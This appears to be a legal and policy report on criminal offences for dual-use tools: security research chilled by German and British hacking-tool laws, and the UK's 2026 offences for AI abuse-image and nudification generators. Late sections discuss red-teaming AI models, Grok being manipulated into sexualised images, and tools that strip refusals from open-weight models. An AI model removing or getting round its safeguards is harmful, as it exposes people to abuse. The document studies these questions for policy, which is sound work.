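Even if prosecutors rarely use an offence, careful people have to consider it before they publish. *Strafrechtliche Aspekte der Entwicklung von Open Source Software zur Qualitätssicherung von Kommunikationssystemen* (Bergmann, 2009) examined this problem for SIPp, a free program that simulates huge numbers of calls to test whether an internet telephone system can handle them. A version extended for internal tests could make the calls appear to come from any address, which made the tests more realistic but also made the program more dangerous in an attacker's hands.

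Bergmann concluded that the 2007 law did not prevent the release of such software as open source, but he still advised companies to check thoroughly which criminal offences might apply before publishing it. His own analysis took up a master's thesis, and a volunteer who wants to share a hobby project probably cannot pay a lawyer to do that work, as a telephone company can.

Restraint also favours people who can show prosecutors that they are legitimate. A testing company has contracts and clients who will vouch for it. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance notes that people under 18 can be overrepresented among computer misuse suspects, and that suspects may be more likely than other offenders to be neurodivergent. Prosecutors should take age and mental health into account when deciding whether a charge is in the public interest. But a 17-year-old who downloaded an intrusion program to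 understand it may have only his own word as evidence of his purpose.

A person suspected of breaking section 3A by downloading a program may accept a police caution to avoid a trial. If so, no court decides whether the download was a crime, but the suspect must admit the offence and the caution goes on their criminal record. In 2018 there were 51 cautions and 51 prosecutions for offences under the Computer Misuse Act, according to The Register.

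## Measuring the effect on defensive research

Researchers call it a chilling effect when people abandon lawful work, hide it or move it abroad because they fear legal trouble. Court statistics don't include, for example, a developer who reads about a new offence and deletes her program before anyone complains. Most of these decisions leave no record. The most direct evidence comes from people who publicly withdrew something and explained why.

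### German tools that disappeared in 2007

Some Germans reacted to section 202c before it took effect. Five weeks earlier, on 6 July 2007, Schieder (2007) wrote in *End of ROCKate soon*, a message to the mailing list of the anonymity network Tor, that he would stop developing and distributing his program ROCKate. He knew politicians said they were only after criminals, but he didn't trust the law's wording. He offered the project to anyone who wanted to take it over. Someone replied on the list, questioning whether the law covered ROCKate at all.

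Later that month, the developer of KisMAC, a program for finding and testing wireless networks, also quit because of the law and invited people elsewhere in the EU or in the United States to continue his work. According to Engadget's *KisMAC dev calls it quits* (2007), commenters said the program had gone a long time without real updates, so the law may have ended a project that was already in decline.

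The research group Phenoelit closed its German website, which listed the default passwords of various network products. Dark Reading's *Hacking Germany's New Computer Crime Law* (2007) reported that an American site operator took over the content. Phenoelit had a better reason to worry than most, because section 202c has no purpose test for passwords. But the list remained available, so defenders lost little apart from its German hosting.

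Stefan Esser's withdrawal lasted longer. In March 2007 he ran a "Month of PHP Bugs", publishing flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, along with code that demonstrated them. In August he replaced all the code with a notice saying that even nmap was now illegal. He said that reasonable prosecutors would probably leave researchers alone, but that the risk was too great (SecurityFocus' *German anti-hacker law* (2007)).

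In September 2009, a blogger studying web hosting security looked for one of Esser's demonstrations and found only the withdrawal notice, which he reprinted in *Repercussions of bad German laws on security research* (2009). Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had rejected Esser's reading of the law four months earlier. Withdrawn material apparently does not return after a narrow court ruling, at least not quickly. Esser stayed in the field. His biography in *Utilizing Code Reuse/ROP in PHP Application Exploits* (2010), a Las Vegas talk, lists a "Month of PHP Security" that same year.

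The security company n.runs had taken down BTCrack, a tool for cracking Bluetooth connections, by 22 August. On 25 September, Zoller (2007) announced in *n.runs AG puts §202 law to the test* that the program was back, now with source code for a Linux version. Jan Münther, the company's technical chief, told Dark Reading for *German Researchers to Test New Anti-Hacker Law* that he expected no consequences but was willing to go to the country's highest court if there were any. That evening, Higgins (2007) reported in *Virtual Civil Disobedience* that n.runs had received only thanks and encouragement. A developer working alone would have found it harder to take the same risk.

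### Work that nobody started

The fullest account of the German effects comes from opponents of the law. Kurz, Lindner and colleagues (2008), in *Stellungnahme anläßlich der Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen den § 202c StGB*, wrote the Chaos Computer Club's opinion for the constitutional case. It includes a letter from Jürgen Schmidt, an editor at the computing magazine *c't*, who described what his staff had given up:

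- They removed 16 tools from a DVD for network administrators, including the password cracker John the Ripper. Some of the tools had appeared on earlier discs.
- They ran their latest short tests of antivirus software without the home-made viruses they normally used to see whether a product could recognise something new.
- They did not write a program to measure how quickly an attacker could exploit a serious flaw in Debian Linux, though they would have run it only against their own test machine.
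- They never released a video showing how easily someone could break an outdated form of Wi-Fi encryption, partly because they were unsure what they could legally show.

These examples are more informative than a list of closed websites because they identify specific defensive work that did not happen. Schmidt also explained why there are so few. His colleagues rarely deleted a link at the last minute and were much more likely to leave out a doubtful tool from the start, because they had no time to consult the legal department. One assistant kept a harmless inventory program out of the magazine's software directory because it recorded computers' hardware addresses.

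The opinion also quotes Felix von Leitner, who ran a security company. His staff, working for a foreign bank, downloaded a public exploit, ran it against the bank's server and found traces of earlier break-ins. He said that for a German bank they would have had to stop once they saw the server's software was out of date. Under the 2009 decision he could probably have gone ahead, since the client had consented. His German clients were getting worse tests because of a reading of the law that the court later rejected.

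Other claims in the opinion are weaker. Kurz and colleagues reported that most security consultancies had reduced their services, and that most of those they asked had a plan to move work abroad, but they did not say how many they asked. They also suggested that stricter laws in some countries might explain why the number of new vulnerabilities recorded by an American centre fell by about 10%, from 8,064 in 2006 to 7,236 in 2007. But the count was worldwide, and section 202c was in force for less than five months of 2007.

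Critics made similar predictions in Britain. In ITPro's *CMA amendments have "chilling effect" on security research*, Malcolm Hutty of the London Internet Exchange warned that cautious site owners might shut down, and Richard Clayton said that the new tool offence could push researchers out of the country. No comparable list of British withdrawals seems to exist, either because British developers were less frightened or because nobody collected the cases.

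### Hewlett-Packard leaves a contest in Tokyo

At Mobile Pwn2Own, researchers win prizes for breaking into popular phones. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about software flaws, was due to run the November 2015 contest at a conference in Tokyo. On 2 September the conference's organiser told a mailing list that Hewlett-Packard would not take part because its lawyers were concerned about how Japan applied the Wassenaar controls. Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called this the first genuine research casualty of the new wording.

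HP withdrew its sponsorship of the hacking contest because of the complexity of obtaining import and export licences in real time. It had reportedly spent more than $1 million studying the rules, according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. In an example carried by MacSurfer, the organiser said that contestants often debug their exploits at the last minute, and that it was unclear what licence someone would need to carry the finished code on a memory stick from Japan back to the United States.

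Hewlett-Packard had sponsored the sister contest in Vancouver that March. Canada also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the organiser thought the Canadian controls were much clearer and easier to follow. Because the sponsor, type of event and year were the same, the two contests form a rough natural experiment. The comparison suggests that how each country wrote its rules mattered more than the decision to control exploit tools, though it rests mainly on the organiser's opinion of those rules.

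The organiser said he would hold the contest despite the withdrawal, ordered his own cage for blocking radio signals and looked for other people to fund prizes. By November 2017 at the latest, the Zero Day Initiative was back in Tokyo. Gorenc (2017), in *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo*, announced more than $500,000 in prizes, and Childs (2017), in *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017*, expected the largest mobile edition so far. The Wassenaar members did not publish their exemption for vulnerability disclosure until that December, so the exemption cannot explain the return. Japan may have clarified its own rules in the meantime, or the organisers may have learned how to get the licences.

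### Asking 75 companies for permission

A researcher can reduce her legal risk by asking the manufacturer for permission first. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) tested how well this works by having four reputable security researchers write to 75 companies. Two were university professors and two worked independently, one in the United States and one in the EU.

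The companies sold consumer electronics or software in the United States and ranged from startups to some of the country's largest firms. Each researcher asked to "evaluate, alter, and potentially circumvent" the security of one named product, such as a printer, a drone or a smart home device. About half of the emails mentioned the DMCA, the American copyright law that bans circumvention. If a company did not answer, every researcher except the independent American one sent a letter to its legal department.

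| Who asked | Companies asked | Companies that replied |
|---|---|---|
| Senior professor | 9 | 8 |
| Junior professor | 29 | 22 |
| Independent researcher, US | 17 | 3 |
| Independent researcher, EU | 20 | 3 |

Of the 36 companies that replied, 15 gave permission and five refused. Ten sounded interested but never gave an answer. The experimenters ended the other six conversations, usually because the company insisted on a phone call, which they could not standardise.

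For their main comparison, they left out those six companies and 16 others that might never have received the request. Of the remaining companies, 13 of the 33 contacted by the professors gave permission (39%), compared with two of the 20 contacted by the independents (10%). A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028), and a gap remains when all 75 companies are included (34% and 5%). Mentioning the DMCA made no statistically significant difference.

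Thirteen of the 15 companies also attached conditions to their permission. Most wanted advance warning of any findings, four wanted editorial control over what the researcher published, and two required a confidentiality agreement. A researcher who accepted editorial control would no longer have risked a lawsuit, but the company could have suppressed her results.

Four people are too few to show that a university address caused the difference. The professors may have been better known, or written on subjects the companies cared about more. The companies also differed. In the main comparison, 15 of the 33 companies the professors wrote to had a published policy on vulnerability reports, compared with 3 of the 20 the independents wrote to, and companies with a policy seemed somewhat more willing to agree. But privately owned companies also seemed more willing to agree, and the independents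 wrote to more of those. A follow-up could remove most of these doubts by having the same person write under different affiliations, though that would require some deception.

Recruitment for the experiment also provided a little evidence. Two academics and one independent researcher agreed to take part but then withdrew. Two of the three did so because they feared retaliation from companies they worked with, and worried that even asking for permission could harm them.

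### Surveys and interviews

The same team also surveyed researchers. They invited 1,369 people who had posted to public mailing lists about vulnerabilities, and 110 gave usable answers. The US National Science Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation funded the project.

About 49% of the 110 respondents had feared legal action over their research, and 22% said that someone had threatened them with it. Two had been defendants in court. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them to leave a particular target alone. To avoid leading respondents, the team mixed this statement with four others about obstacles such as a lack of computing power or data. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the statement about legal concerns as with the others.

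Only 8% of those invited gave usable answers, and people with a bad experience had more reason to reply. If nobody else invited had received a threat, the true rate would be 24 in 1,369, or less than 2%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how little a survey with such a low response rate can establish. The sample is also biased the other way, because anyone who had left the field out of fear would probably not have been posting to the lists.

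In 2016, a working group convened by the US telecommunications agency NTIA surveyed 414 security researchers online. About 60% said that the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. This result concerns what researchers do after they find a flaw, and those who avoid the company might still publish the flaw or sell it.

In 2018 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, published a study based on interviews with 20 researchers. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reported that some disclosed flaws through intermediaries and others withheld public disclosure. They also followed rules they had set for themselves. Some wanted to limit legal risk, while others wanted to protect third parties or their own reputations. If a researcher keeps an exploit private for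 all three reasons, nobody can say how much the law contributed to that decision.

In Britain, most of the figures come from the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies to reform the Computer Misuse Act. In November 2020 it found that 80% of security professionals worried about prosecution for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The campaign launched another survey in July 2024, but its *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) still relied on a 2023 survey in which 71% of threat intelligence researchers worried about accidentally breaking the Act. The 2020 and 2023 surveys covered different groups, so the two figures don't show a trend.

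The submission does not say how many people answered or how the campaign found them. It also warns that without reform, Britain could lose more than 18,400 skilled professionals to other countries, almost a third of the 58,000 skilled jobs it says the industry supports. The Act has been in force for more than 35 years, so a forecast on that scale needs evidence that people have already started to leave.

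### Fear and lost research

The American survey shows that the number of people who fear legal action is a poor measure of lost work. Of the respondents who had feared legal action, 31% disagreed that legal concerns had ever stopped them from studying a target. Just over half of those who had feared it, or about a quarter of the whole sample, said that fear had led them to drop or change a project.

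Even those projects were not all lost. Some respondents released their findings anonymously or gave them to a journalist. Others destroyed their notes, and one "sat on a vuln for a decade". A survey that records only whether people have "changed a project" counts an anonymous report and a ten-year delay as one case each, although the report still gets the flaw fixed and the delay leaves every user exposed and gives attackers time to find it.

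Fear of the law can also have good effects. A researcher who worries about the law may test on her own equipment instead of a stranger's server, or take more care with personal data. A government that wants to know how much an offence hinders defenders has to separate this caution from the kind that kept *c't* from attacking its own test machine.

### Which law people are afraid of

Only the German withdrawals can be traced fairly confidently to a tool offence, because several of the people involved cited section 202c at the time. Hewlett-Packard withdrew over export licensing. The letters to the 75 companies were about permission to test products, which matters mainly under copyright, contract and access laws. The survey of 110 researchers covered legal action in general, and respondents mentioned everything from licence terms to the federal computer crime statute.

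CyberUp's figures cover the whole Computer Misuse Act, but its complaint is about access. Its submission proposes defences to sections 1 and 3, but none to the tool offence in section 3A. Witnesses before MPs in February 2026 made the same complaint. John Child, a law professor, said that blanket criminalisation discouraged collaboration and reporting, and the chief scientist of the security company NCC Group said that routine defensive investigations could put people at legal risk (CyberUp Campaign's *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026)). Repealing section 3A would not make an analyst less afraid to look inside a criminal's server.

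The laws can also reinforce one another. Hutty told ITPro that companies might use the new British tool offence to send takedown demands to researchers who had exposed their flaws, even if prosecutors did not intend to bring a case. A researcher who gave in would probably report a civil threat when surveyed, although the criminal offence had made that threat credible. Surveys could handle this by asking researchers which project they last changed, how they changed it, and exactly what they thought might happen to them.

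### What a better study would compare

A more convincing study would count security tools released before and after a law, in a country that passed it and in one that did not. Suppose German developers released 100 tools in the year before section 202c and 80 in the year after, while releases by American developers, who faced no new law, fell by 5%, from 1,000 to 950. If German releases would also have fallen by 5% without the law, there would have been 95, so the law would account for 15 of the 20 fewer releases.

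These numbers are invented, but archives of old mailing lists and software repositories could supply real ones. The United States is a suitable comparison because it has no general tool offence. Britain is less suitable. Section 3A took effect in England 14 months after section 202c did in Germany, but Parliament had passed it in 2006, so British developers may already have become cautious. Schieder's announcement shows that people react to a law before it takes effect, so the "before" period should end before the bill becomes news.

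The study would also have to follow developers instead of web addresses. If 10 of the 15 missing tools reappeared on foreign websites, Germany would have lost some of its industry, but defenders would have lost only five tools. A study that looked only at German sites would count Phenoelit's password list as lost. It would also help to weight tools by how many people used them, because a plain count treats a weekend script the same as a scanner that thousands of administrators depend on.

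A similar method could measure the effect of access laws separately. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* lists Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal as EU countries that have legislated to protect researchers. If those protections matter, researchers there should start finding more flaws than their colleagues in similar countries. In Belgium, reports to the national agency would be a misleading measure because the safe harbour requires people to report flaws to it, so reports would go up even if nobody did more research. Flaws credited to Belgian researchers in international databases would be a better measure.

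China adopted new rules on handling vulnerabilities in 2021, and the Atlantic Council described its legal environment at the end of that year as fraught with the potential for a chilling effect. Defensive research could also be compared before and after these rules, but they concern how people report flaws, so the comparison would be little help in measuring the effect of laws on tools.

### Researchers who test AI models

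People who test AI models for safety have described similar fears, mostly about companies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that AI developers' terms of service discourage independent testing because the rules against misuse also forbid much of what testers have to do. For example, to check whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a tester has to ask it for that help. Researchers therefore risk losing their accounts or being sued.

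Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would commit them not to sue over good-faith research that follows the usual rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect such researchers from having their accounts suspended. An independent body such as a university could help decide who qualifies, to keep companies from favouring friendly researchers. The experiment with the 75 companies suggests that the concern about favouritism is reasonable, and also that relying on universities could leave out the independent researchers who most need help.

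A promise like this would not bind prosecutors. It would also do little for someone who studies an open-weight model on her own computer, since she has no account to lose. If a government banned refusal-removal tools, a researcher who used one to test what a model could do without its safeguards would need protection in the law itself. Testing whether an image generator can produce child abuse images raises another problem, because making such images is illegal.

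There is little evidence that AI researchers have abandoned work. Those who asked for a copyright exemption did not identify any dropped projects. This may mean that account bans are more of a nuisance than a barrier, but people who give up early are also unlikely to write to the Copyright Office.

The best-documented interruption since then, when Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, was not caused by fear. Better evidence on individual researchers may come from Park, who has been recruiting people through *Research on legal risk experiences* for interviews about legal risk under American and British law. She asked for good and bad experiences, and for cases where someone seriously considered the risk and nothing came of it.

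## AI image generators that are already criminal

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 created two tool offences for AI image generators. Section 72 deals with generators of child abuse images. Section 99 deals with generators of fake intimate images of adults, often called nudification apps because they turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* treats them quite differently:

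| | Section 72 | Section 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply |
| Test | Someone made or adapted the thing for creating child abuse images | A reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied the thing for creating fake intimate images |
| Main defence | The accused did not know what the thing was and had no cause to suspect | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
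| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| On the list for the testing defence | Yes | No |
| In force | Not by 25 August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

### A purpose test without "primarily"

Under section 72, it is an offence to make or adapt a thing to create child abuse images or to help someone create them. The images include realistic fakes and some drawings. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use.

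This is a purpose test, like the one in the Budapest Convention, but it leaves out the word "primarily". Suppose a man trains a model on both adult pornography and child abuse images to sell it to people interested in either. If the law said "primarily", he could argue that most of his customers only wanted pictures of adults. Section 72 does not seem to allow that argument, because he adapted the model for creating child abuse images, even if he also adapted it for other purposes.

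Ministers and their critics have both described the offence as narrower than its wording. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence targets offenders who optimise models "specifically" for this material and "will not criminalise AI developers". Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who had campaigned for the offence since 2023, complained that ministers had limited it to files "deliberately and exclusively created" for abuse, according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026). The section contains neither "specifically" nor "exclusively". The developer of an ordinary image generator still falls outside the offence, even if some users misuse it, because she did not make it for this use. The missing words matter more to someone who sells an "uncensored" model and hints to customers at what it can do.

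The possession offence depends on the maker's purpose, not the holder's. Someone who downloads an abuse-image adapter out of curiosity and never runs it has committed the offence unless a defence applies. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act does not cover possession, and it requires proof of a criminal purpose for obtaining a hacking tool.

Section 72 covers the adapter, even though it is a file of numbers and not a program, because a "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". The section also covers "facilitating", so it doesn't matter that an adapter does nothing until someone loads it into a model. The general fine-tuning library that the offender used to train the adapter is outside the offence because nobody made the library for the purpose that section 72 covers.

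Ministers added the word "service" in March 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer, welcomed the change, saying that providers of the "underlying infrastructure" could no longer evade responsibility. That seems too strong, because a cloud company that rents computers to everyone has not made or adapted them for creating abuse images. The change more clearly affects someone who keeps an adapted model on his own server and charges for each picture, so that customers never receive the model itself.

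The reach of "facilitating" is less clear. An offender who wants to train an adapter may first write thousands of captions for the training pictures. The captions are information in electronic form, and he wrote them to help create abuse images, so on a literal reading the text file is an illegal generator. A court might well find the captions too remote from the creation of the images.

### What a reasonable person would consider

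Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would conclude that the accused made or supplied the thing for creating fake intimate images. The test does not depend on what the accused intended.

A company might sell an app with the slogan "See anyone without clothes", while its founder sincerely regards the app as a joke that nobody would use on a real photograph. Under section 3A, a supplier of hacking tools must at least believe that criminal use is likely, so by that test the founder could be not guilty. Under section 99 his belief is irrelevant, because a reasonable person who read the slogan would have no doubt about what the app was for. Equally, a developer who secretly hopes that people will misuse her ordinary photo editor is not guilty under section 99 if nothing about the editor or the way she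 sells it suggests that use.

Outward signs of a criminal purpose also matter under the German Constitutional Court's 2009 test, but that test requires an actual purpose, and section 99 does not. This makes the section 99 offence easier to prove, but it also makes liability harder for a developer to predict, since the Act does not list the circumstances that count.

The definition of the generator does not mention consent, so an app that lets adults make nude pictures only of themselves still counts as a generator of fake intimate images. Its maker has to rely on the defence of having taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. If the app runs on the company's servers, the company could require a live photograph of the user and refuse to process any other face. Someone who publishes an adapter for the same purpose cannot impose such checks, because anyone can download the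 file and use it on any photograph. A court might decide that the only reasonable step was not to publish the adapter.

Section 99 also leaves out possession, which several peers had wanted to include. Amendment 298, from the Conservative peer Baroness Bertin, would have made it a crime to possess software designed to create nude images of people without their consent. Clement-Jones supported it as a way of closing a loophole "before it widens further" (Hansard). Viscount Colville also supported it, and said that the apps were so common in schools that pupils had come to see them as normal (Hansard). With use that widespread, however, a possession offence could have made a great many teenagers suspects.

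The government added the ministers' offence later, by an amendment in the Lords, according to the House of Commons Library. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) reads it as aimed at providers and distributors. A person who only uses such an app can still commit an offence through the images they create. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime since 6 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026), and creating an indecent fake of a child was a crime long before.

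### What the accused must prove

The defendant must prove every defence in the two sections. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person charged with possession has a defence if they prove that they were sent the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person charged with possessing, supplying or offering a generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect.

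The words "cause to suspect" set a low threshold for guilt. A student who downloads a bundle of 200 free adapters probably has no cause to suspect anything if one of them is an abuse-image adapter with a meaningless file name. If the file name hints at its purpose and he didn't read the list, he may have had cause to suspect, and his honest ignorance would not help him. Section 99 has no defence of ignorance, though the reasonable person test partly serves that purpose.

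Three further defences apply to both offences:

- The accused acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world.
- The accused was a member of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ (the domestic, foreign and signals intelligence agencies) and was carrying out the agency's functions.
- The accused worked for or assisted Ofcom, the communications regulator, and was carrying out its online safety functions.

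Police officers would use the first defence, but it does not mention the police, so a charity or a private researcher could also try to rely on it. They would be taking a considerable risk, because a court might not accept that general research into a model's weaknesses is for "the prevention of crime", and because the defence covers only the generator, not any illegal picture a researcher produces with it.

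Both offences also apply to British nationals and companies that act abroad, and a director who consents to a company's offence commits it too.

### Websites that host the files

Model-sharing websites store huge numbers of user-uploaded adapters. Both sections protect a host that did not know a file was an illegal generator when a user uploaded it, if the host promptly removes the file or blocks access to it after finding out. Companies that merely carry internet traffic, or store it briefly to speed up delivery, have their own exemptions.

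This rule protects a website more than the ordinary defence in section 72 protects an individual. A person who passes an adapter to a friend is guilty unless he proves that he had no cause to suspect what it was. A host loses its protection only if it actually knows what it is hosting. The sections also say that the host "does not commit an offence", without requiring it to prove anything, so the prosecution would probably have to prove that it knew.

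A host therefore has no duty under these sections to look for illegal adapters, and it may be hard to establish what a suspicious one does. Nobody can tell from an adapter's parameters what pictures it will produce. Its name, description and sample prompts will often be enough to tell. When they aren't, the obvious check is to load the adapter and run it, which could create an illegal image.

### Which offence is in force

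The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but most of it takes effect only when ministers appoint a date. Their first regulations brought section 99 into force on 29 June, but not section 72. The official text of 25 August still marked section 72 as "prospective", and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires further regulations to bring it into force. Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice decide when the equivalent offences take effect in their own jurisdictions.

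The less serious offence took effect first. In the summer of 2026, selling an app that undressed adults was a crime under the new law, but possessing a model trained to produce child abuse images was not yet a crime, although producing or keeping the images was. This is odd for a measure that the government had presented as urgent. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to remove them, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet gives this as an increase of 26,385%, which implies 13 videos the year before. The IWF also found a webpage linking to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse.

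Ministers may want the rules for lawful testing to be ready before section 72 starts.

### Permission to test

To find out whether an image generator can produce child abuse images, a developer has to try to make it produce them, and a successful test creates an illegal image. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), testers risked committing an offence even if they produced the image inadvertently. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, wrote to the opposition that companies were "legally blocked" from testing or faced significant legal risk (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025)). As a result, they could not find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

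Sections 111 and 112 are meant to solve this. They let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including the new section 72 offence and creating and possessing child abuse images. The original bill covered only tests involving child abuse images. In November 2025 ministers widened the power to include extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

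The sections took effect on 29 June 2026, but they do not protect anyone until the Secretary of State makes the regulations, which both Houses must approve, and then authorises particular testers. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, Parliament has no say over individual authorisations, which ministers regard as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission, and they can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The memorandum justifies this flexibility by citing how fast AI changes. A committee of the Scottish Parliament sent questions about the power to both governments in January 2026.

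The likely testers are AI developers and charities such as the IWF, which the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions by name. Officials in the Home Office or another department could also receive authorisation. The government also planned a group of experts to help design safe testing. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), the group's work would include preventing leaks of illegal material and supporting researchers whom the testing might distress.

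The defence covers only people with an authorisation. Section 111 does not prevent the Secretary of State from authorising a university or a single researcher, but a person who studies open-weight models at home would have to apply, perhaps pay a fee, and meet conditions written with organisations in mind. This restriction is easier to defend than the accreditation rule in the reported British plan for security researchers, because a hobbyist who tests an image generator may end up possessing illegal abuse images, a risk that does not arise from scanning a hospital's website. Offenders could also easily claim a wider defence.

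A second gap looks more like an oversight. The list of offences in section 112 omits the one in section 99. Running an existing nudification app to test it should not be an offence under section 99, which does not cover possession or use. But a tester may also need to fine-tune a model to find out how easily someone could turn it into a nudification tool, and that could count as making or adapting one. She would have to argue that she was preventing crime, or that keeping the result on a locked computer amounted to taking all reasonable steps. The Secretary of State can add section 99 to the list by regulations. According to the memorandum, ministers wanted that power partly in case later legislation "inadvertently" failed to update the list.

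### Models that nobody made for abuse

Kidron objected mainly that the testing defence allowed companies to test but did not require them to. "Permission is not enough," she told the Lords on 2 March 2026. The children's charity NSPCC had made the same complaint when ministers announced the defence, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

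Her Amendment 209 would have required providers of online services, including large language models, to assess whether people could use them to create child abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom or the National Crime Agency, and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. For companies outside the Online Safety Act, which regulates online platforms, the penalty could have reached £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

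Her supporters pointed to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Kidron cited an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate that people had used it to make at least 23,000 sexualised images featuring children. Section 72 would have been little use, because nobody seems to have made Grok for that purpose. Clement-Jones said that the bill did not address general-purpose models that people could easily manipulate into producing the same images. Lord Russell, another crossbencher, called the models designed for abuse "the tip of the iceberg".

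Section 99 might reach a little further. Its definition includes services, and if a company kept an image-editing feature running after months of publicity about its use for making fake nudes, a reasonable person could conclude that the company was supplying it for that purpose. The company would then have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps. This argument is weaker for tools that do more besides undressing people.

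Hanson replied that Amendment 209 would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. The government had tabled its own amendment that day, which would allow ministers to extend the Act to AI services such as chatbots. Kidron answered that officials had told her the government's amendment would not cover the same things as Amendment 209. Lord Davies, for the Conservatives, sympathised with her aim but asked by what standard anyone would judge a company's assessment of itself. The Lords rejected Amendment 209 by 145 votes to 121.

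Hanson's preference for regulation over a criminal offence seems reasonable for general-purpose models, since a regulator can order a company to improve a filter without deciding what the company made its model for. Kidron's doubts about timing were reasonable too. She said Ofcom had been unable to act against Grok itself and was pursuing X for distributing the images, which meant waiting until people had made and shared them.

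### Tennessee and the European Union

Tennessee's 2025 law covers software "specifically designed" to create child abuse images. The Budapest Convention's drafters rejected the word "specifically" because of problems of proof, and it could cause the same problems in Tennessee. The man who trains one model for two kinds of customer would say that he designed it for pornography in general. But the Tennessee and British tests should give the same answer for an adapter trained only on abuse images, because its maker could not point to any other use.

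The EU has been working on both a criminal rule and a regulatory one. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted for a revised child abuse directive that would criminalise AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child abuse offences, almost exactly the Budapest Convention's wording. The vote set the Parliament's negotiating position and did not create an offence. Even if the directive is adopted, courts can't convict anyone until member states put it into national law.

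The EU's ban on nudification apps, which also covers AI systems that produce child abuse material, has got further, and began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment to the AI Act, in force since July, introduced the ban. The AI Act is a product law, which regulators enforce mainly through fines on companies. An anonymous seller of adapters has little to fear from a fine that nobody can collect, so section 72 would work better against that seller. A company with European customers and a large turnover may take the EU ban more seriously than the chance that a British jury will convict one of its directors.

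### Why these laws met less resistance

In the March 2026 debate on section 72, the peers who objected wanted the law to cover more tools and to require more of their makers. No peer asked for a narrower offence, although critics had wanted one when Parliament debated hacking tools in 2006.

The main reason is probably that child abuse images have almost no lawful use. The owner's permission largely determines whether a network scan is lawful, but nobody's permission makes it lawful to create a child abuse image for ordinary purposes. Lawmakers therefore only had to separate criminal users of the generator from the small group who test, investigate or regulate, and they could name most of that group in the Act.

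Section 99, which covers nudification software, supports this explanation. The software has some lawful use, because an adult can lawfully make a fake nude of herself or of someone who agrees to it. Ministers wrote a more cautious offence for it, with a lower maximum sentence, no ban on possession and a defence for makers who try to prevent abuse. The same ministers worked on both offences in the same Act, and they came closer to the problems of hacking law when the output could be innocent.

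That is only part of the explanation. Few politicians would want to be seen defending software for producing child abuse images, so some doubts about the reverse burdens or the breadth of "facilitating" may have gone unspoken. The large AI companies also had little to object to, because section 72 doesn't cover their general-purpose models and the testing defence gives them something they needed. The government opposed the proposal that would have burdened them, Amendment 209. A law against tools that remove refusals from language models would lack most of these advantages, since much of what a model writes after its refusals are removed is legal.

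## Drafting and testing a restriction on AI fine-tuning tools

A drafter who wants to stop people from removing a language model's refusals first has to decide what to restrict. When someone alters an open-weight model and passes it on, a law could target any of these:

- The training code is usually a general library, which a hospital training a model on its discharge letters needs just as much as someone removing refusals.
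- The dataset contains the examples the model learns from. Researchers collect similar material to test whether a model refuses.
- An adapter holds only the changes to the model.
- An altered model is a complete copy with the changes built in, so whoever downloads it needs no further tool.
- A hosting site stores files that its users upload, and often knows little about them.
- A paid fine-tuning service trains a customer's model on its own computers, so it can inspect the data and test the result before handing it over.

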